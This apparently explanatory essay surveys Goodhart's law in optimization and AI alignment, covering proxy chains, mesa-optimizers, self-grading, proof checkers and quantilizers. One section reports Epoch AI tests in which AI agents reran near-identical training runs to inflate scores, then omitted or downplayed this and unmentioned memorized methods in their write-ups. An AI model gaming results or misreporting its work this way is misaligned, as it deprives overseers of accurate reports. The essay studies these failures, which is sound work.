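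Kwa and colleagues suggest that, if the tails are light, Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall because the errors aren't independent of the true value. In Kwa and colleagues' example, the true value V follows a standard bell curve. The proxy is exact when V is below −1 or above 1, and has bell-curve errors in between. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every V. Yet as the required proxy score rises, nearly all the options that reach it have V between −1 and 1 and a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value of these options approaches 0, but it actually approaches 1, because among the options with errors, those with a higher V reach the required score more easily. With either limit, the average true value levels off, whereas it would keep rising without bound if the errors were independent of V.

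So we can't judge the danger from the shape of the tail alone. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) used the tail to separate a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and added a "benign" form, in which the proxy loses its correlation with the goal among the selected options while the goal keeps rising. The pupils with the highest marks in the school example are an example of this.

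Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed an example in which errors with a lighter tail do more damage. The goal's value averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and large errors tend to occur where it is small. If the density of errors falls as 1/x³, options with a proxy score above 100 have an average goal value of about 1/10,000. If it falls as 1/x⁴, a lighter tail, the average is about 1/1,000,000.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* calls for a principled limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI, which requires choosing a quantity to limit. A cap on KL divergence would allow the policy at 0.003 nats. A cap on the reward would stop that policy, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it changes the system's goal. Their example is an agent that trades shares, where very large gains and losses are a real part of the goal. If its reward is cut off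 at some maximum and minimum, the agent has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

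## Optimizers that set and pursue their own proxies

Many optimizers make their own proxies. In most of the examples so far, someone outside the optimizer supplied the proxy, as the ministry did with its test. But a school under orders to raise test scores also writes mock exams and judges its teachers by the results. The second-order claim is that an optimizer that sets, learns or revises its own proxies is subject to Goodhart's law again at each level.

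The second-order claim is about what happens after people pick a goal, so it differs from the regress of standards, which arises when they try to justify a goal and every one they state turns out to be another proxy. The second-order claim can hold even if nobody doubts the goal. For example, everyone may agree that a campaign should end smallpox in one district, but its managers may still judge villages by reported cases, and village officials may judge nurses by how promptly they send in their forms. Conversely, two friends who argue about what makes a life worth living may run into the regress without optimizing anything.

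The second-order claim combines three narrower ones:

1. Dilution: along a chain of proxies, each made from the one before, agreement with the first goal weakens.
2. Inheritance: an optimizer that another optimizer has produced may pursue an objective that is only a proxy for the other optimizer's proxy.
3. Self-grading: a system that chooses, revises or grades by its own measures removes the outside check that would reveal the gap.

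Dilution follows from a short calculation, given some assumptions about the chain. Inheritance is only a claim about what may happen, so one clear case would establish it but wouldn't show how common it is. Self-grading implies that people are less likely to notice the gap, but not that the gap gets wider.

### What a chain of proxies loses

Suppose the ministry judges education by a national test. Schools prepare for the test with mock exams, and teachers prepare for the mock exams with weekly quizzes. Between quizzes, teachers judge progress by homework marks. To save time on marking, one school instead counts the minutes each pupil spends on a homework app, a measure five links away from education.

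Let X₀ be education and X₁ to X₅ the five measures, each in standard deviations above the average. Suppose they all follow bell curves and each depends only on the one before:

Xₖ = rXₖ₋₁ + √(1 − r²) · Zₖ,

where Zₖ is fresh bell-curve noise, independent of everything earlier in the chain. This is the formula for a single imperfect proxy, applied repeatedly. Putting the expression for X₁ into the one for X₂ gives r²X₀ plus noise that has nothing to do with education, so the correlation between X₂ and X₀ is r². Each further link multiplies it by r again.

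In the table, r = 0.9 and the winner is whichever of 1,000 pupils scores highest on the last measure in the chain. On average, the winner scores 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on that measure.

| Links | Correlation with education | Winner's expected education |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

The ministry would have to choose from about 1.5 million pupils by app minutes to do as well as it does choosing from 1,000 by the national test. But every figure in the last column is positive, so the chain of proxies weakens the gain without reversing it, and stronger selection still raises expected education. On these assumptions, a school that relies on a proxy for a proxy for a proxy is not necessarily doing harm.

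Part of this result holds even if the variables don't follow bell curves. If each measure depends only on the one before it, no measure can carry more information about the goal than an earlier one. This theorem is called the data processing inequality. In the example, the national test carries 1.20 bits of information about education and the app minutes carry 0.31.

Picking the pupil with the most logged minutes does worse than picking at random only under a further assumption. One such assumption is that the relationship between minutes and learning changes at the extreme. Among ordinary pupils, more minutes may mean more study, but a pupil three standard deviations above the mean may be awake until two in the morning and learning less than anyone. Heavy-tailed errors, such as those from an app that keeps counting all night, can remove nearly all of the gain from selection. If the errors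 are independent of education, they can't push the winner's expected education below that of a random pupil. They can do so only if large errors are more common where education is low, perhaps because the pupils who leave the app running have stopped studying.

The remaining possibility is an adversary, against which even bell curves offer little protection. The multiplication rule assumes that each link adds independent noise. Suppose instead that a software company redesigns the measure every year, each time shifting it a little further in the direction that helps its sales. A correlation can be treated as the cosine of an angle, so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees. Five turns of that size in the same direction add up to about 129 degrees, which gives the final measure a correlation of −0.63 with education. Each year's measure still has a correlation of 0.9 with the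 previous year's, yet the best of 1,000 pupils by the final measure is on average 2.05 standard deviations below average in education. Comparing the latest measure with education itself would reveal the problem, which year-to-year comparisons would miss.

That comparison also shows that the dilution stops if someone builds a new measure by looking at education directly. The new measure has a correlation of 0.9 with education, no matter how many measures came before it.

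### An optimizer one level down

Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) explains a mesa-optimizer as an optimizer one level down from another. *Mesa* is a Greek prefix that some alignment researchers use as the opposite of *meta*. The article's example is evolution, which for a long time shaped animals' behaviour mechanically but eventually produced people, who make their own plans. Evolution selected for reproduction, but people want food, company and sex. Those desires used to lead to reproduction fairly reliably, but many people now use contraception.

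In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a model that is produced by an optimization process and itself searches for options that score well on an objective. They call the process that produces the model the *base optimizer*. In machine learning, this is usually gradient descent. A program that tries out new training methods would be a *meta-optimizer*, one level above, because its task is to produce a good base optimizer.

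Why might the two objectives differ? *Take Goodhart Seriously* gives the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" to the belief that a trained model does whatever its training objective rewards. It divides the model's shortfall into three errors, none of which can be negative:

- approximation error, because no setting of the network's parameters may match the ideal behaviour;
- estimation error, because engineers train on a limited sample of cases;
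- optimization error, because training stops before it finds the best setting.

The assumption is true only if all three are zero. Estimation error matters most here because it changes what the training rewards. In the paper's example, a vision model learns to recognize insects from photographs taken in nature. Most of the insects sit on leaves, so the model learns to treat leaves as a sign of insects and fails when an insect appears against an unusual background.

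This only partly supports the inheritance claim. A model that gets one photograph in a million wrong also violates the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, but that error is no cause for concern. The insect classifier also doesn't look for ways to get more leaves. The same small error does more harm in a system that searches. A mesa-optimizer with leaves as its objective would look for ways to get more of them, and it could then reach situations that the training photographs never covered.

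### Manheim's rocket

Manheim thinks that most control systems don't optimize much, but that mesa-optimizers are the critical exception. A later post in the same 2019 series describes them as control systems that a selection process has built. Manheim's example is a rocket. Its engineers can easily compare thousands of simulated designs, but the guidance system they choose has to steer one real flight. It uses simplified physics because it has to react quickly. The engineers may let it correct its own estimates, for example when the engines give 98 per cent of the expected thrust, but not let it decide to orbit twice instead of once. Manheim thinks that giving such a system more freedom is dangerous but perhaps necessary in complex settings.

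The guidance system can fail at its task, or succeed at a task that isn't quite what the engineers wanted. It also can't reconsider the parameters it received, so if the real atmosphere behaves differently from the simulated one, it will keep steering by settings that no longer suit the flight. Manheim expects causal failures to be particularly nasty for this reason.

Manheim tentatively sorts the failures that come from a mismatch between the two optimizers:

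- A *mesa-superoptimizer* is cleverer than the base optimizer and finds ways around its model.
- A *mesa-suboptimizer* has a simpler model, and falls into a trap that the base optimizer could have foreseen. A guidance system that treats the weight of the fuel as constant would be an example.
- A *mesa-transoptimizer* has different goals or a different picture of the world, like an employee who cares more about a promotion than about the firm.

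Differences in how two optimizers model the world can cause problems even when they seem to have the same goal. A commenter imagined one optimizer that measures a room's temperature with a thermometer on the wall and another that uses a thermometer on the floor. Each could succeed completely according to its own thermometer.

The base optimizer would need a model of the mesa-optimizer's behaviour to anticipate these failures, and Manheim infers that it must therefore be larger than the mesa-optimizer. That would permit only mesa-suboptimizers, and Manheim doubts that anyone can guarantee this limit. A commenter replied that size might matter less if the two shared a design that the base optimizer understood. But gradient descent doesn't model anything, so in machine learning the people who run it have to anticipate the failures.

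Manheim also argues that a mesa-optimizer that acts on the world typically won't share the base optimizer's goals, because if it did, the base optimizer could run tests without giving up control. This argument looks weak. Engineers hand control to a guidance system because nobody on the ground can react in time, and they would do so even if it shared their goals. The reason to expect a mismatch is that many objectives fit a limited set of training cases.

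According to the post, a mesa-optimizer is only a trial if its results are tested against the base optimizer's goal before they count. If it fails, the engineers can discard it and start again, which they can't do with a rocket in flight. Self-driving cars fall between the two, since each trip has real consequences but its data can be used to update the model for the whole fleet.

The inheritance claim also leaves open whether an inner objective that departs from the proxy will be closer to the original goal or further from it. A pupil who studies mathematics only for the test may come to love it and spend evenings on problems that no examiner would set. This pupil has strayed from the ministry's proxy but met its goal more fully than the proxy required. The chain calculation excludes such cases because it assumes that education affects the later measures only through the earlier ones.

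### Rats, dopamine and departments

Layered proxies can arise without computers. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1902 campaign against rats in Hanoi. French officials feared plague and paid for each dead rat. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, they paid for tails instead. People soon noticed live rats without tails, which residents may have spared so that they could breed. Some residents also farmed rats. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their now worthless animals, and the rat population surged.

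The switch to tails moved the proxy one step further from the goal, since a corpse at least meant one dead rat, while a tail was only a sign of a corpse. The surge happened because residents had aims of their own and were producing tails in a way that directly damaged the goal, not because of the extra step.

John and colleagues describe all such cases with four terms. A *regulator* pursues a *goal* by rewarding or selecting *agents* according to a *proxy*. None of these has to be conscious, and they ascribe goals to peahens only because the birds behave as if they had goals.

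| | Addiction | Peacocks' tails | A company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Brain circuits that set priorities | Peahens | Managers |
| Goal | The person's wellbeing | Healthy offspring | Profit or a mission |
| Agents | Neural representations of actions | Peacocks | Employees and departments |
| Proxy | Dopamine signals | Plumage | Performance indicators |
| Constraints | Self-control, law, social pressure | Natural selection | Monitoring, market competition |

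In the brain, dopamine is a rough estimate of whether something deserves time and energy. A burst of it strengthens the neural connections behind whatever the person has just done. Many addictive drugs raise the signal directly, so the brain overvalues taking them. Sensitivity to dopamine also declines, which leads the person to take larger doses and makes everything else seem less worthwhile. Reinforcement alone is enough to separate the signal from what it is supposed to estimate, without the deliberate search for loopholes that a manager's subordinates might make in the bonus rules.

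John and colleagues argue that regulators rarely do without proxies because they can't observe most goals directly, can't predict every consequence of an action, and have to choose between options. Choosing consistently between any two options requires ranking them, which John and colleagues argue implies a single scale, even if that scale summarizes many things. The proxy is then under pressure to diverge from the goal when it has consequences for the agents and there are many ways to raise it that don't serve the goal. John and colleagues expect this pressure to grow with the complexity of the system, but say that nobody has rigorously tested this.

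An agent at one level can regulate the level below. General management regulates departments, which regulate subdepartments, and John and colleagues think that living systems may also work through a cascade of proxies. This resembles the chain from education to app minutes, except that in their account, further selection acting on the regulator limits drift. A company whose departments all chase useless indicators loses money, and competitors may put it out of business. A ministry faces less of this pressure. John and colleagues say that proxy failure can persist and go far where regulators face few constraints, as in some human institutions.

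The number of layers in a hierarchy therefore doesn't reliably predict how badly it will fail. Five layers that each face consequences for missing the goal may stay closer to it than two layers that face none. But markets also select by a proxy. Bankruptcy corrects a company's drift away from profit, which John and colleagues list among the proxies for prosperity and wellbeing.

Their account of addiction only works if the addict has a goal that differs from what the addict does. They report that the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy took the opposite view in 1988, that taking the drug shows the person prefers it. On that view dopamine can't be a failed proxy, because the addict has no separate goal for it to fail to track. The example of Maria's evenings raised the same question, and neuroscience alone doesn't answer it. The biological cases are also open to dispute, and a reply to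 the article denied that runaway sexual selection is a failure.

### Marking the same paper twice

In all of these cases, an observer who could see the goal would see the drift. Self-grading is a problem because it removes that observer. In the school example from the beginning, pupils with a mark of 90 have an expected education of about 71. If the ministry gives them a second test with different questions, they will average about 71, because the new test has its own errors, and the 19-point drop will reveal the gap. Marking the original papers again will not reveal it, because the first test's errors will remain and the pupils will still average 90.

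If the two tests share half of their error variance, the pupils will average about 80 on the second, and the ministry will see half of the gap. The more error a check shares with the measure used for selection, the less of the gap it reveals.

When a system grades its own work, the same errors can affect both the work and the grade. If it misunderstood the question, it will probably judge the answer by the same misunderstanding. But it can sometimes catch its own errors, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. For example, a pupil who has solved an equation incorrectly can substitute the answer back in and see that the two sides differ.

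A system can also change its own measure without anyone intending it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* discusses recommendation systems whose suggestions alter what people click on. Those clicks become training data for the next round, so the system partly shapes the standard it has to meet. The paper leaves this effect out of its main argument because research on it is at an early stage.

### What Epoch AI's tests found

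*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents could easily misjudge their own work. The agents had to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper that introduced the technique. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

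Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, the part of Sol's method that the rules allowed achieved 15 per cent, and Sol seems to have copied that part from earlier methods it had access to.

Both agents reported more than this. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from chance variation, deliberately bringing on the optimizer's curse. The transcripts show that both recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns in passing, for some of the metrics, and Sol didn't mention them in its own. Both agents also described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and they barely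 acknowledged the existing work behind those mechanisms.

Owen and Bye don't say whether this was cheating, confusion or incoherence. People found evidence of the problem by reading the agents' transcripts. A reader with only the write-ups could have counted both projects as successes, and so could an automated system that used the write-ups to decide what to try next.

Newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of the human technique, which it had evidently memorized and didn't mention. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique, gave up after several bad results, and presented a change that had contributed little as its main novelty.

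Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that the leading models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent against the standard Epoch sets for people. They write that benchmarks suggest greater ability than this because they often compare a model with earlier models instead of with people, because they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train for them.

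*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. The models preferred their own output to better human work.

That preference is the most direct evidence here for the self-grading claim, because it concerns the judge as well as the work. Suppose a model grades two reports, its own, which deserves 6 out of 10, and an employee's, which deserves 7. If the model adds 2 points to anything written in its own style, it ranks its own report first, 8 to 7. If developers trained the model on such grades, its writing would shift further towards its own habits and away from the better report, while its average grade rose.

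Neither test trained a model on its own verdicts, however. They show a bias that such training could amplify, but not how quickly, or whether occasional human grades would stop it. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization shows that a model can really improve by learning from its own output, but only if something identifies the mistakes correctly.

### Reed's Goodhart singularity

Many people expect that once AI systems can do AI research, each generation will build a better one until they surpass people at everything. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a group of AI researchers isolated in a data centre would only appear to be doing this. The argument has five steps:

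1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example won't help, because for most tasks the relevant data don't exist.
4. Simulation won't help either. The automated researchers can't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand, and some of the data come only from markets, where people reveal preferences that nobody could have known beforehand.
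5. The data will therefore have to come from using AI throughout the economy.

Reed compares the usual training of language models to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. A model that has read a lot about the card game Dominion can write convincing advice, because its training rewards advice that looks good, but it may still play badly. Similarly, an AI trying to make its successor better at winning elections could check its progress only against a benchmark, so it would raise the score without learning whether the successor could win over real voters.

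Reed's evidence for the self-grading claim in the fourth step comes from coding. SWE-bench asks models to fix problems in real software and grades the fixes automatically. Reed reports that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that pass. This shows that the scores are too high, but not that progress is only apparent. Suppose the share of a model's fixes that pass rises from 60 to 80 per cent. If maintainers would accept half of the passing fixes in both cases, the useful share has risen from 30 to 40 per cent. The useful share would have stayed at 30 per cent only if the proportion of passing fixes that maintainers would accept had fallen to 37.5 per cent. Checking for such a fall requires maintainers to review fixes from both before and after the rise in scores.

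Benchmarks can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in a related test, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. If every broken task rejected all correct solutions, a model that solved the tasks properly could score no more than about 70 per cent, and training it to score higher would reward something other than good code. Outside evaluators also have difficulty, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

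Aouad and colleagues derived a bound for reward optimization that resembles Reed's position. With no comparisons to learn from, the possible gain is zero, however much computing power is used. But their model treats each answer's reward as independent of every other's, so practice on one task never helps with another, whereas people who expect rapid self-improvement assume that it will. Reed sees no compelling evidence of such transfer in current training, where engineers may spend a week building an exercise to repair a single weakness. This is a reason to doubt present methods, but less of a reason to doubt the methods that automated researchers might find. Reed answers that automated researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one.

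Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* is more cautious, and lists real-world data as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with computing power. Reed admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess. The argument also applies most strongly to models trained in complete isolation. A company that lets its models work for customers each month, and looks honestly at what the customers keep, has an outside check, even if most of the training happens between those periods of work.

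### Where the check is exact

Reed makes an exception for coding, because the text of a program is the program itself, not a description of it. Mathematical proofs are a clearer exception. A proof checker such as Lean takes a statement and its proof, both in a formal language, and tests every step against fixed rules. Unless the checker has a bug, it accepts a proof only if the statement follows from the axioms.

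The link between passing the checker and being correct has a correlation of 1, so it loses nothing when the correlations along the chain are multiplied. A system can write a million proofs, keep those that pass, train on them and repeat, and the millionth theorem will be as true as the first. Optimizing harder doesn't help it pass with a wrong proof. This is the exam that betulaster's professor wanted, except that the system can't bribe the marker as long as it can't alter the checker. Even if nobody looks at its work for months, the system isn't really grading itself, because the checker determines which proofs pass.

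A proof checker's exactness covers only the statement as written. Suppose someone wants a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and enters the claim that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. This claim is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A system would refute it immediately, and the checker would correctly accept the refutation. The person meant positive numbers, but the checker can't determine whether a formal statement matches what someone meant.

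Programs raise the same problem. An engineer might ask for a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in order, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The engineer has to add that the output must contain the same items as the input, and perhaps that the program must finish in a reasonable time. A short specification covers nearly everything anyone cares about in sorting, but nobody has a comparable one for a program that advises patients.

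A system that also chooses what to prove needs some measure of which theorems are worth proving. If it counts theorems, it can prove that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 1 = 3, and so on indefinitely. It could favour short statements with long proofs, but many of those are dull. It could learn to predict which results interest mathematicians, but then it would be optimizing a model of human approval, even if all its proofs were correct.

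## Acting well without a final objective function

Most decisions have no check as exact as a proof checker. For those decisions, nostalgebraist advises both people and AI systems to "chill out". In a passage that Demski quoted under Sotala's post, nostalgebraist recommends a strategy that works better when one's model is wrong. The strategy avoids the "jump to the end", which means going straight to whatever the model rates best without a "continuous traversal of the intervening territory". Demski liked that last phrase, but neither he nor nostalgebraist could define it formally.

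### Small steps, familiar ground and stopping early

In the same thread, Shmi recommended "cautiously iterating with periodic feedback", because people can't introspect on most of what they want and often know only that something feels right or seems fishy. On this reading, the traversal means taking small steps and checking the results after each one.

A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *All I know is Goodhart* gave numbers that we can use to test this, applied here to a town's buses. The town judges its service by the number of express buses. Residents value a local bus twice as much as an express, but nobody has noticed because the town has always had ten local buses. With x expresses and y local buses, the service is worth x + 2y. The town has 20 drivers and starts with 2 expresses, so its service is worth 22. Adding expresses raises this to 30, when there are 10 of each. After that,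 every new express takes a driver from a local bus, and with 20 expresses the service is worth only 20, less than at the start.

Adding express buses one at a time doesn't prevent this if the town looks only at the number of expresses, which rises at every step. Small steps help when they produce some other feedback, such as complaints from people who have lost their bus. If complaints start with the eleventh express, the town can respond to them by going back to ten, without having to turn them into a formula.

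The commenter used the example to argue that someone can know about Goodhart's law and still not know when to stop. If all 20 drivers were already busy, the first extra express would do harm, but if drivers were unlimited, the town should never stop adding expresses. It should also replace every local bus with an express if a local bus were worth only half as much. Dagon thought that people can usually work out the range in which a measure is good enough, and that the hard part is finding triggers for reconsidering the measure and "checksum metrics", separate figures that show when something has gone wrong.

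Another option is to stay near familiar cases. The town has only run between 1 and 4 expresses, so it could stop at 4. This is safe, but the service would be worth only 24, and the town would never learn that it could be worth 30.

### Valuing events instead of worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski offers an account of how anyone can have preferences to act on without deriving them from a function. He opposes what he calls reductive utility, the view that a rational agent has a function that computes a number from a complete physical description of the universe. On this view, someone who cares about beauty would need a function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

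Demski prefers the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. It attaches both probabilities and values to *events*, which are things the agent can think about, such as "I take the job", whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from outcomes and gambles between them. The framework doesn't need complete worlds, which would be events that settle every question. Its axioms even assume that every event can be divided further.

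The values do have to fit together. If D(A) is the value of event A, and A and B can't both happen, then

D(A or B) = [P(A)·D(A) + P(B)·D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose Nadia has a job offer in another town. Taking it and making friends there would be worth 8 to her, and taking it without making friends would be worth 2. She thinks these are equally likely, so taking the job is worth 5. Staying is worth 4, so she plans to go.

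That night it occurs to her that her father would be on his own. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he would manage, whether or not she makes friends. Taking the job and making friends would be worth 9 if he manages and 2 if he doesn't. Without friends, the values are 3 and −2. Taking the job is therefore worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2 if she makes friends and 1 if she doesn't. Taking the job is worth 3.6 overall, so she decides to stay. If she then learns that a neighbour will look in on her father, and raises his chance of managing to 90 per cent, taking the job is worth 5.4 and she takes it.

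Nadia can see from the formula that her original 8 is inconsistent with her new, finer values, but not which she should change. She could have decided that she was being too gloomy about her father. She never needed a function over complete worlds, and tomorrow she may think of something else that divides these events again.

Suppose that before she thought of her father, Nadia had typed her original values into a job-search program. The program searches 1,000 vacancies and finds one at the far end of the country where she would almost certainly make friends. By her old values, this job is worth nearly 8. But her father would have only a 10 per cent chance of managing, so by her present values it is worth about 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.7, which is less than staying. The old values were a reasonable summary for thinking about one offer. A search over many offers is much more likely to find a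 job that scores very well on those values but is bad in the respect they leave out.

This is why Demski sees a Goodhart-like risk in keeping an old function. Nadia's present values aren't a true goal either, and she may revise them next week. As in Relative Goodhart, the damage is a divergence between two sets of values, here those of the same person at different times.

The framework removes the fixed target, but it doesn't require anyone to optimize less hard. Nadia still takes whichever option has the highest value at the moment, even if that option is extreme. Demski calls his view conservative because it stays close to ordinary expected utility theory.

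### A button that can wait

Demski also argues that some reasonable preferences don't correspond to any function that a computer could evaluate. Suppose you get 10 points for pressing a button on any day, but lose 10 if you never press it. A program scoring complete histories would never finish scoring a history in which you never press it, because it could never rule out a later press.

An agent that only keeps track of its expectations avoids this problem. Suppose it starts with a 50 per cent chance that it will ever press the button, with half of that chance falling on the first day, a quarter on the second, and so on. After one day without a press, the chance drops to 1/3 and the expected score to −3.3. After three days without a press, the chance is 1/9 and the expected score is −7.8. Pressing today is always worth 10, so the agent presses at once.

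A critical review of Demski's post changed the example so that a randomly chosen computer program runs in the background and the button goes down on the day the program halts. Anyone can simulate this day by day, but no computer can calculate the chance that the button ever goes down, so keeping track of expectations doesn't always help. The reviewer also objected that the framework doesn't specify what language an agent uses to state its events, or how values should change with observation. Demski later conceded that he had combined several separate points into "a false dichotomy for illustration".

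Demski's preferred version relies on logical induction, a theory of how to hold reasonable expectations about questions whose answers one can't yet compute. It requires only that nobody can too easily exploit the agent's expectations for a sure profit. When waiting has some benefit, such an agent may keep expecting to press the button soon and never press it. Its expectations are coherent, but anyone who built it would object, so coherence is not enough. Demski asks what feedback people could give to correct a mistake like this.

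### Learning from feedback that may be wrong

*Learning Normativity*, which Demski posted in November 2020, starts from how children learn language. They hear plenty of mistakes, adults sometimes correct them wrongly, and the grammar rules in textbooks have exceptions that nobody has listed. Yet nearly every child learns to tell correct usage from incorrect, and some come to write better than their teachers. Demski wants AI systems to learn what people mean by "should" in a similar way, without treating any source of information as the final authority.

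His reason is the recursive argument, stated as an engineering problem. A system could learn people's values instead of pursuing a written version, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that someone has to specify how it should learn. The system could learn that too, but someone would have to specify how. Demski thinks each step gains something but leaves a new specification problem. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* describes the mistake that recurs at every level. People mean "good things are roughly in this direction", but the system gets something closer to "good things are precisely this".

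Part of the remedy is to treat feedback as evidence of limited strength. Suppose a system gives a sentence equal chances of being right or wrong, and a teacher marks it wrong. If the system treats the mark as evidence favouring "wrong" by 4 to 1, its probability that the sentence is wrong rises to 80 per cent. Two equally strong pieces of evidence that the sentence is right would then lower it to 20 per cent. If the system had treated the mark as certain, no later evidence could have lowered the probability.

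This works for occasional slips but not for a teacher who always makes the same mistake. Three wrong corrections, treated as independent evidence, favor the error by 64 to 1. Demski therefore also wants systems to reinterpret feedback, for instance by learning that a person's judgments are worse just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad". He wants people to be able to give feedback on how a system reaches its answers, since a system that manipulates its judges may get good marks for every answer. That feedback has to cover the whole system, including any part that supervises the rest, because an unsupervised supervisor would have the same problem.

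A commenter suggested that the system should treat feedback as an attempt to communicate. In the word game Codenames, a player who hears the clue "blue" can reason that a partner who meant *sky* and *water* would have said "weather". Demski agreed that his own proposal didn't include this kind of reasoning, but objected that the system would then be stuck with its designers' model of communication. The commenter admitted having almost no theory of how a system could move beyond that model.

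Learning at every level may not be necessary. One reader thought a good enough way of interpreting feedback would do, as long as people could notice when it stopped working and replace it. Demski doubted that people would know how capable the system was, and therefore whether their way of checking it still applied.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Demski turned to *quantilizers* to build a system that never fully relies on its own way of scoring options. Jessica Taylor proposed them while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's 2015 announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper*, gives the example of a maximizer that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't account for whether it causes a crash.

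A quantilizer uses a proxy and a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as the distribution of actions competent people would take. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps those in the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of those actions at random, with the same relative probabilities as in γ. It imitates γ when q is 1 and approaches a maximizer as q approaches 0.

Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Leaving aside ties at the cut-off, Q(a) is γ(a)/q for actions in the top fraction and 0 for the rest, so it is never more than γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the cost of an action, which can be anything that the proxy ignores, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

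Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a).

The expected cost therefore rises by at most a factor of 1/q.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the timetables that experienced planners draw up leaves the hospital without a night bus, and nobody has told the program that this matters. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1 per cent by passenger numbers will choose such a timetable at most one time in 100. A maximizer might choose one every time. If passenger numbers follow a bell curve, the quantilizer's timetable averages 2.67 standard deviations more passengers than a typical one. Picking from the top 10 per cent would reduce this to 1.75, but the hospital would lose its night bus at most one time in 1,000.

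No method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected proxy score than a quantilizer. To guarantee that expected cost rises by at most a factor of 1/q, whatever the cost function is, a method must never make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, because that action might be the only costly one. A quantilizer maximizes the expected score within that limit by raising the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions as far as allowed until the total reaches 1.

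Because a quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become, it can also be safer than a cap on KL divergence. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a policy with a divergence of 0.003 nats was 10¹⁴ times as likely as the base policy to produce a proxy error above a million. A quantilizer with q = 1 per cent has a divergence of 4.6 nats, over a thousand times as much, but can't make any error more than 100 times as likely.

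The strength of the guarantee depends on the trusted distribution. In the setting of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent can choose at random among states whose observed reward is above some threshold. If 100 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9, and 10 of them have a true reward of 0, the average true reward is at least 0.81. If 90 of them have a true reward of 0, the guarantee falls to 0.09. The paper concludes that the bounds depend heavily on such assumptions.

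A distribution that makes disasters unlikely may make great successes unlikely too. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a system drawing a single action from what good people would do is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. If only one plan in a billion would solve the problem, q has to be around one in a billion before the quantilizer is likely to find it. The bound then allows harm to rise a billionfold.

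### Quantilizers that select quantilizers

Demski's *recursive quantilizers* also learn the proxy, the trusted distribution and q. Each candidate is a program that supplies four things: an answer to the question people asked, a scoring method for candidates, a trusted distribution over candidates, and a value of q. To produce a new candidate, the system draws three existing ones, takes the scoring method from one, the distribution from another and q from the third, then quantilizes. It repeats this until the distribution of candidates stops changing, then draws one candidate and reads off its answer.

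People can then give feedback at any level. If they dislike an answer, they lower the probability of the starting distributions that lead to it. They can do the same if they dislike how candidates score each other or how candidates score methods of scoring.

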